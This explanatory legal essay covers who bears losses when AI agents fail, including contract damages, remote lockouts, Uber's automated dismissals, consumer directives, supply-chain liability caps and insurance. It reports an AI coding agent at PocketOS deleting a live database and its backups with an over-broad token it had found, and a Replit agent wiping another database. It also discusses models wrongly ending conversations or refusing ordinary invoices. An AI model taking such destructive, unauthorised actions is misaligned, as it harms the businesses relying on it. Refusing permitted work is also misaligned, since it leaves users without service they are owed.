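Suppose the AI agent stops without excuse after month seven of the fixed year. The owner hurriedly hires a replacement, who charges €900 for the remaining five months. The tax office also charges her firm a €400 penalty because the AI agent had failed to file a tax return. Her claim is €900 + €400 = €1,300.

Damages for breach should put her where performance would have put her, and performance would have cost her €1,200. The €500 she paid for five months of bookkeeping that she never received should therefore not be added.

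| | If the provider had performed | After the stop | With €1,300 in damages | With €1,800 in damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee paid to the provider | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Replacement | €0 | €900 | €900 | €900 |
| Penalty | €0 | €400 | €400 | €400 |
| Damages received | €0 | €0 | −€1,300 | −€1,800 |
| Her total cost | €1,200 | €2,500 | €1,200 | €700 |

With the extra €500, she would get a full year of bookkeeping for €700. She could instead take back the €500 and claim the penalty plus the €400 difference between the replacement's price and the unused fee, but the total would still be €1,300. If she had paid monthly, she would not have paid the last €500 and could claim only €800.

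The provider is most likely to dispute the penalty, by arguing that it was not foreseeable under *Hadley v Baxendale*. But a late-filing penalty is about the most predictable result of not filing a tax return, so a provider that had agreed to file would have to pay it. The penalty could be too remote if the provider had agreed only to sort receipts and did not know that anyone would use its work for a tax return. A loan that the firm lost because its accounts were late would normally be too remote as well, unless the owner had told the provider about it beforehand.

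A customer cannot recover losses that she could reasonably have avoided. If the AI agent sent a clear cancellation in July and the return was due in October, she had three months to find someone else, and her claim would fall to €900. If it stopped silently two days before the deadline, she had no such chance. Providers therefore have a good reason to monitor for AI agents that stop working and to tell customers quickly. The provider's terms may also cap the amount she can recover.

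### Locking the customer out

A business can often disable something the customer is using, as well as stop its own work. A bookkeeping provider's AI agent might wrongly match a payment, treat a customer's bill as unpaid, and lock her out of seven months of accounts. UNCITRAL would count the lockout as an action by the provider's system, since its guide covers even a connected device that operates a valve on a pipeline.

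The German Federal Court of Justice has ruled on remote locking in a case about electric car batteries. Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* explains that a French bank leased batteries to drivers who had bought their cars separately. Its standard terms let it remotely block recharging after ending a lease for cause. A consumer association challenged the clause, and on 26 October 2022 the court held it invalid, at least against consumers.

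The court objected that the clause reversed the usual positions of the parties. If the bank wrongly ended a lease, the driver would have to act to keep using a battery he was still entitled to use. A driver who withheld rent because the battery was faulty also risked a shutdown. The lock would generally disable the whole car, which was worth far more than the battery. The driver could not reasonably fit another make of battery. The bank could protect itself by asking for a deposit or claiming compensation for use after the lease ended.

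In a law-school exercise based on the litigation, Kainer and Halkenhäuser use a clause that requires 14 days' warning before the lock. A warning would give a driver time to object, but he would still have to go to court if the bank ignored him.

The owner locked out of her accounts is in a similar position to the drivers. Her records are probably worth more to her than the subscription, and she cannot easily recreate them elsewhere. But she is not a consumer, and her accounts sit on the provider's server, whereas the bank's battery was a physical object in the driver's possession. Ferner Alsdorf, a German law firm, thinks the ruling could have a lasting effect on software law as well as leasing. A sensible rule would let a provider suspend new work for a customer who has not paid, but require it to let her export her existing records.

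American law is more tolerant of electronic self-help. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender with a security interest in equipment may disable it after a default without going to court, provided the lender does not breach the peace. For software, much depends on what the customer agreed to. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v Jack Farrell Implement* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota accepted a remote shutdown after customers stopped paying, because their contracts allowed the supplier to end the licence. In *Franks & Son v Information Solutions* (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma sided with a customer whose supplier had hidden a shut-off device in the software.

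In a third dispute, in October 1990, the software company Logisticon disabled programs that ran warehouses for the cosmetics maker Revlon, which had withheld payments because it thought the software was faulty. As a result, Revlon could not ship from two distribution centres for about three days. The companies settled, so no court decided which of them was right.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a uniform law on software licences, first allowed electronic self-help subject to advance notice and other safeguards. A 2002 amendment banned it after strong opposition from business customers. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the act, both before the ban.

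All of these suppliers intended to disable the software, but an AI agent may lock a customer out because of an error that no employee notices. A right to disable the software after non-payment does not cover a customer who has paid, so such a lock is a breach. The provider might argue that the lock was unexpected, but article 8 of the Model Law would help only if the owner should have known that the provider did not expect it. It is hard to see why her knowledge should matter after she has lost a day's work.

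### Drivers dismissed by software

European law gives stronger protection to individuals whose income depends on the contract. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person must then be able to get a human to intervene.

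Uber drivers tested this rule in Amsterdam, where the ride-hailing company has its European headquarters. In early 2021, a court there ordered Uber to restore the accounts of drivers in the United Kingdom within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The court accepted that software alone had dismissed them and that this made the decisions invalid. But Uber had failed to appear, so the court gave a default judgment without hearing arguments against the drivers' claims.

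When Uber did defend itself, it won at first. WageIndicator's case note *March 2021* describes a claim by four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Software flagged suspicious behaviour, and Uber said that two employees then had to agree before it closed an account. The judge held that this was enough human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber relied on its risk team in Kraków but gave no examples of drivers whom the team had contacted before deciding whether to close their accounts for good, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court found no evidence that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court Chambers), so it treated the decisions as solely automated. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under European guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change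 the result.

The drivers also won a right to an explanation. Metikoš reads the rulings as requiring companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber could not withhold everything as a trade secret. It was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, with €4,000 more for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

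A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million. OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026) says the suspensions took place between 2020 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaints, explains in *Automated decisions* that software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, with no human involved. Uber has announced an appeal, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*.

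The EU's Platform Work Directive has a stricter rule for companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

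The directive also fills a gap that concerned Metikoš. The Amsterdam court applied the right to an explanation only to fully automated decisions, so a driver might not get one if an employee had approved the software's recommendation. Article 11 of the directive covers decisions that software has "taken or supported".

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, expected the rules on automated decisions to be challenging in some countries. National legislators and courts will also have to decide what happens to a dismissal that no human approved. The directive requires correction or compensation, but these articles do not state that such a dismissal is void.

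A country could adopt these rules alongside article 5 of the Model Law, which protects a termination that no human reviewed. The two appear to conflict, but the Model Law gives way to data protection and labour law. A retailer's AI agent could then cancel a contract with a supplier, but a delivery platform's agent could not dismiss a courier. The directive would not cover the staff of the Stockholm café that Mona helps to run, because a café is not a labour platform. If Mona dismissed a barista without human involvement, the barista could still rely on the GDPR and Swedish employment law.

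### When a consumer's digital service ends

Suppose the man in Hamburg pays €240 for a year's use of an AI tax assistant, and it stops after seven months. He is a consumer, so the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 protects him. The directive covers services that let a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. If he had hired an accountant who used the same AI model, other rules would apply, because the directive excludes professional services that a human performs with the help of software.

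The company must keep the service working as agreed for the whole year, and an interruption counts as a defect if it is more than negligible or keeps recurring. The customer must normally give the company a chance to fix the defect before ending the contract, but can end it immediately if the company has declared that it will not fix the defect or if this is clear from the circumstances. If the assistant generates a message that the service will not resume, the message should count as the company's declaration, for the same reasons that a chatbot's statements to a shop's customers count as the shop's.

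He then gets back €100 (5 × €20) for the time the service did not work and for the rest of the year. The company must pay within 14 days of learning that he has ended the contract. It must usually also let him retrieve the material he created or uploaded, free of charge and in a commonly used format. The directive leaves damages to national law, so German law determines whether he can also recover a late-filing penalty.

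A company may change a service during the contract if its terms allow the change for a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra and the company clearly informs the consumer. For example, it might replace the model with one that no longer handles foreign income. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the consumer can end the contract within 30 days free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

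In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate rules for digital content and for services. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, however careful the trader was. A trader who supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, and a customer can ask for repeat performance or a price reduction of up to the full price. An AI tax assistant has features of both. If a court classified it as a service, the company might argue that it took reasonable care and that the AI agent stopped anyway. That would not be a defence to a claim that the company had promised twelve months of service and supplied seven.

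EU and UK law also let courts strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts. The legislation lists terms that may be unfair. These include terms that let a business end the contract at its discretion when the consumer has no similar right, and terms that let a business that ends the contract keep payments for services it has not yet supplied. A company therefore could not safely rely on a clause that allowed its AI agent to close the account at any time and keep the €100.

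### Conversations that Claude ends

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end some conversations. The models were to do this only in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, according to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* (2025) reports that the feature applied only to Anthropic's consumer chat apps. Anthropic introduced the feature as part of its work on model welfare, though it was unsure whether models have any welfare to protect.

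Ending a conversation is closer to refusing one task than to ending the contract. Storyboard18 reports that the user can immediately open a new conversation from the same account, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic has therefore not terminated his subscription, nor has it repudiated the contract, since it remains willing to answer him in the next chat.

Whether Anthropic was entitled to refuse depends on what it promised. Its consumer terms require users to follow its usage policy and allow it to suspend or end the access of those who do not. The policy forbids asking for instructions for mass violence, so a user who repeatedly does so has no right to an answer. The case is less clear if a user only insults the model, because being rude to software is not obviously a breach of the policy. In that case, Anthropic could argue that it sold access to an assistant with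 this publicly known feature, and that no reasonable subscriber expects it to tolerate endless abuse. That argument should usually succeed, but it rests on Anthropic's interests and the description of the product. A model has no rights under the contract, so concern for its welfare could not justify a refusal that the contract did not allow.

A model might also end a conversation by mistake, for example with a novelist who is writing a violent scene. A paying user could complain that the service was defective, but he would rarely have a claim worth pursuing, because he could edit his last message and carry on. The loss may be greater when the model is doing a long piece of work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its January 2026 statement of how it wants the models to behave, mentions that Claude can also end conversations in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, where a mistake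 could waste an afternoon's work.

Unlike Anthropic, the bookkeeping provider has promised a result. The August 2025 feature would not have interrupted its work, because the provider uses the model through an API, not the chat app. But models also refuse individual requests made through an API. If the model refuses to process the owner's knife invoices, she can hold the provider responsible, whatever the developer's policy allows. She never agreed to that policy, and the provider could have tested the model on ordinary invoices before promising to record them all.

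## Who finally bears the loss

Suppose a bookkeeping provider rents an AI agent from a software vendor, which built it on a developer's model. The agent stops after seven months, and the provider pays the owner of the small firm €1,300. The provider will want that money back from the vendor. The owner has a contract with the provider, the provider with the vendor, and the vendor with the developer. Each can ordinarily sue only the other party to its own contract for breach, so a clause in any of these contracts can prevent the loss from being passed on.

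The owner's own contract may contain such a clause. If the provider's terms cap its liability at one month's fees, she recovers €100 and bears the other €1,200, which includes the €500 she prepaid for months in which the provider did nothing. She could argue that the cap limits damages but not refunds. If she succeeded, she would recover the €500 as well as the €100, and bear €700.

Judges have an obvious reason to strike down a cap that leaves a provider better off for abandoning its customer. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses standard terms can limit its liability for breach only if the limit is reasonable, and the court considers whether the business could have insured itself. German courts are stricter. Even between businesses, they generally don't allow standard terms to limit liability for breach of a central duty to less than the foreseeable loss,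 so the €100 cap would probably fail. American courts usually enforce caps that businesses have agreed on.

### What the developers' terms allow

If the cap fails, the provider has to pay the full €1,300 and try to recover it from the vendor. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses that buy such software, warns that vendors typically supply it "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for the job. They also tend to exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, the losses a faulty AI agent is most likely to cause.

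Vendors have a reason to write such terms, because developers offer them little more. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the business customer "responsible for all activity under its account" and for deciding when a human should review the model's output. Anthropic does not promise that the service will be accurate or uninterrupted, so a vendor whose AI agent stopped halfway through a tax return would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken a promise. Even if it could, the terms exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and the cost of substitute services. The €900 that the owner paid a replacement bookkeeper looks like a cost of substitute services, although the vendor could argue that its own loss was the money it had to pay the provider. Anthropic's total liability cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service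 Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 if that is less than the year's fees.

The AI agents section of OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, tells users, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users are also responsible for purchases and must supervise the AI agent as closely as the task requires. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses gives customers slightly more protection than Anthropic does. OpenAI warrants that the services will match their documentation in all material respects, and its 12-month cap on liability doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But if the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes, a model that makes them still meets the warranty.

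Both developers can also suspend the service. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking its usage policy, or if continuing would materially raise its costs. It accepts no liability for the consequences. One misbehaving user could therefore interrupt the work of everyone who relies on the same vendor. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows suspension when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or in a security emergency. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow. Anthropic may also end the contract for no reason on 30 days' notice. The bookkeeping provider has therefore promised its customers a full year of work that depends on a model the vendor could lose in a month.

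A cap of 12 months' fees may cover a single claim but not many claims at once. Suppose the provider has 200 customers like the owner and pays the vendor €20 a month for each, which makes the cap €48,000. That easily covers one claim for €1,300. But all 200 customers depend on the same model, and if it fails them in the same week, the claims total 200 × €1,300 = €260,000. Even if the vendor paid up to its cap, the provider would bear €212,000. A firm with human bookkeepers rarely faces this problem, because its bookkeepers do not all stop work at once.

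The table shows where a single loss of €1,300 ends up if the fault was in the vendor's software.

| Terms | Owner bears | Provider pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap in either contract, and the vendor promised a working service | €0 | €0 after recovery | €1,300 |
| No cap for the owner, but the vendor sold "as is" | €0 | €1,300 | €0 |
| Provider caps damages at €100 but refunds unused fees, vendor sold "as is" | €700 | €600 | €0 |
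| Provider caps everything at €100, vendor sold "as is" | €1,200 | €100 | €0 |

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* uses "squeezed middle" for companies that cannot recover from their suppliers what they owe their customers. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) reports that US federal courts have begun to accept claims against AI vendors over discriminatory results, while vendors use their contracts to shift more of the risk to customers. Clifford Chance advises buyers to negotiate higher liability caps and a right to see the AI agent's logs, but accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may get neither. Their practical protection is to give the agent less power.

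### Suing someone further up the chain

The owner never agreed to the vendor's or developer's terms, so the caps in those terms do not limit her own claim against either of them. Without a contract with them, she would normally have to sue in negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 is the fullest guide to how an English court would treat such a claim.

The Taskforce expects contract to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that AI as the subject of a contract poses "no special difficulty". Where no contract applies, a careless user is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the careless maker of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable if the harm came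 from a use it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. A claimant therefore has a stronger case against the bookkeeping vendor than against the company that trained the model.

She would probably still lose, for a reason unrelated to AI. English negligence law seldom compensates a purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and a vendor that never dealt with her usually has not. If OpenAI had supplied the model and she won damages from it, OpenAI could recover them from the vendor, because its 2025 agreement requires business customers to cover its costs when someone brings a claim over an application they built. Neither developer makes a matching promise to cover its customers against claims over unfinished work, since both mainly protect them against claims over intellectual property.

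Causation may also be hard to prove. A claimant normally has to show that she would have avoided the loss if the defendant had not been careless, and it may be unclear what a better-tested AI agent would have done. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that courts can draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep records, and that experts can rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards. The final version adds that where several careless parties each contributed to one harm, it may be enough that the defendant's part was material, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes.

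Defendants gain little by arguing that the AI system acted autonomously. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a person and commits no wrong. A stranger whose records are wiped by a business's AI agent therefore has to show that a human chose, tested or supervised it badly, whereas if a human bookkeeper had wiped them, proving the bookkeeper's carelessness would be enough. American courts could plausibly extend vicarious liability to AI agents that act for their designers or users, according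 to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025).

English law narrows the gap with duties that a business cannot delegate. A hospital that owes its patients such a duty may be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. It can then ask the tool's developer to contribute.

### Does English law already suffice?

The Taskforce concludes that existing law can generally deal with harm from AI and that England needs no special liability regime. But Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the Taskforce's statement, lists contract formation by AI among the subjects it leaves out, so the statement does not settle whether the retailer sold 40 desks at €90.

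The Law Gazette reported that Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, also acknowledged "liability gaps" when the Taskforce presented the statement. One arises when a business deploys AI sensibly but it still causes harm. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would fill that gap, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not apply it to pure software. The Law Commission is reviewing this. For now, the victim bears the loss unless she can rely on a contract or some other special duty. The other gap concerns proof of causation. Lavy thought it more theoretical than real, because judges have found ways to resolve comparable problems in asbestos cases.

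The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had reached a much gloomier view seven months earlier. Working with the law firm AWO, it studied four scenarios, including one in which an AI assistant manages a user's purchases and investments badly. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports that they struggled to find any effective route to compensation in all four. Data protection law entitles a user to general information about how a company processes her data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in her case. Nobody has yet settled how careful a developer must be. The study found "no meaningful protection" for businesses and individuals, as quoted in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

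The two bodies were asking partly different questions, so both can be right. The Taskforce considered whether a judge could decide these cases with existing rules, and the Institute considered whether an injured person would actually get any compensation. For a loss of €1,300 the Institute's question matters more, since an expert report on why a neural network stopped working would probably cost several times that.

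A&O Shearman has narrower objections. The Taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who is not liable for stabbings, but a misused model could do far more damage than a knife. The firm also finds it surprising that a software company may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has sent out updates to fix known risks, which seems to reward doing nothing. The firm thinks the danger of leaving a fault in place will usually outweigh this incentive. That is probably true of faults that are likely to injure paying customers.

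### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI agent caused a loss that involved nearly every link in such a chain. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Cursor did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted both.

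The AI agent came across a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution about these details because part of the story came from the chatbot's own explanation. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy, which lacked bookings that rental companies needed that weekend. Particle News' *Claude powered agent wipes PocketOS production database and backups* says Railway later recovered the data from its off-site backups and introduced a delay before deletions take effect.

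The rental companies had contracts with PocketOS, so they would normally claim against PocketOS first. PocketOS could then try to recover the loss from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. Cursor could object that PocketOS had let a coding tool work where it could reach a live system. Railway could note that the request it carried out came with a valid token. Anthropic could point to terms that leave customers to decide when a human should check the model's work. All three could blame PocketOS for leaving such a powerful token where software could find it.

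The "but for" test does not single out one of them, because PocketOS would probably have avoided the loss if the AI agent had asked first, if the token had given less access, if Railway had demanded confirmation, or if the recent backups had been stored elsewhere. An English court can hold several careless parties liable for the same loss, let them divide it among themselves, and reduce PocketOS's damages for its share of the blame. The defendants could hardly call the deletion unforeseeable, because Replit's coding AI agent had wiped another company's live database in July 2025. Two months before the PocketOS incident, Clifford Chance had named that accident as a loss that contracts tend to exclude. In California, AB 316 would stop the defendants from blaming the AI itself.

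It is not publicly known whether anyone claimed or paid compensation. Recovering the data must have reduced the loss, leaving mainly missed bookings and the hours spent rebuilding records. Standard terms usually exclude lost revenue of that kind. After the earlier incident, Replit's chief executive promised the customer a refund, which is roughly what a liability cap based on fees would have produced.

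### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a claim that no disclaimer can remove. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a business. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. She can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so she may be able to sue a model developer. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume part of her case.

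But the directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If an AI assistant deleted the family photographs of the man in Hamburg, he could claim the cost of recovering them, but he could not claim the €250 he lost on a chair he never wanted, because that is a purely financial loss. PocketOS could not claim either, both because it is a company and because its data were professional. The owner of the 40 desks would also get nothing, since a lost bargain is not damage to anything she had.

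This limit makes sense in a law that grew out of cases about exploding bottles and faulty brakes. A manufacturer can estimate how many people its product might injure, but it can't know how much each of them stood to gain from a bargain. Contract law already deals with that loss between the parties to the bargain.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sued over harm from AI under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a link between a company's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Mozilla (2025) objected that the withdrawal leaves businesses and consumers to deal with different rules in 27 member states. The directive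 would have done little for the bookkeeping customer anyway, because it did not cover claims for breach of contract.

### Whether insurance pays

A provider that cannot recover from its vendor might turn to its insurer. General liability insurance is the wrong policy because it mainly covers injuries and damage to physical property, and the standard American form does not count electronic data as physical property. Professional liability insurance, which covers careless work, suits the bookkeeping claim better. However, such policies often exclude liability that arises only because a business promised more than the law requires, such as a guaranteed refund. Gunderson Dettmer, an American law firm, lists inaccurate promises about what an AI product can do among the risks that companies should consider when buying insurance.

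PocketOS would have needed cyber insurance. Many cyber policies pay for restoring data and for income lost during an outage, but some pay only after an attack or security breach. A coding tool that the company installed itself is hard to describe as an intruder, so a policy that also covers accidental system failures would have been more useful.

Older policies rarely mention AI, so policyholders can argue that they cover it. Insurers have started to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies, which applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. A deployer therefore has to check at each renewal whether new exclusions have removed cover it had the year before,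 as they may have.

Some insurers sell the missing cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI tools. According to the *Financial Times*, the policy might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers dropped from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. That would help a provider whose AI agent got worse after a model update. It would help much less if the agent had always been liable to stop once in a thousand jobs, because its performance would not have dropped.

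A single claim for €1,300 may fall below the amount the provider has to pay before its insurance starts. Claims from 200 customers, totalling €260,000, would exceed that amount, but insurers fear simultaneous failures most. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but could not afford an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.
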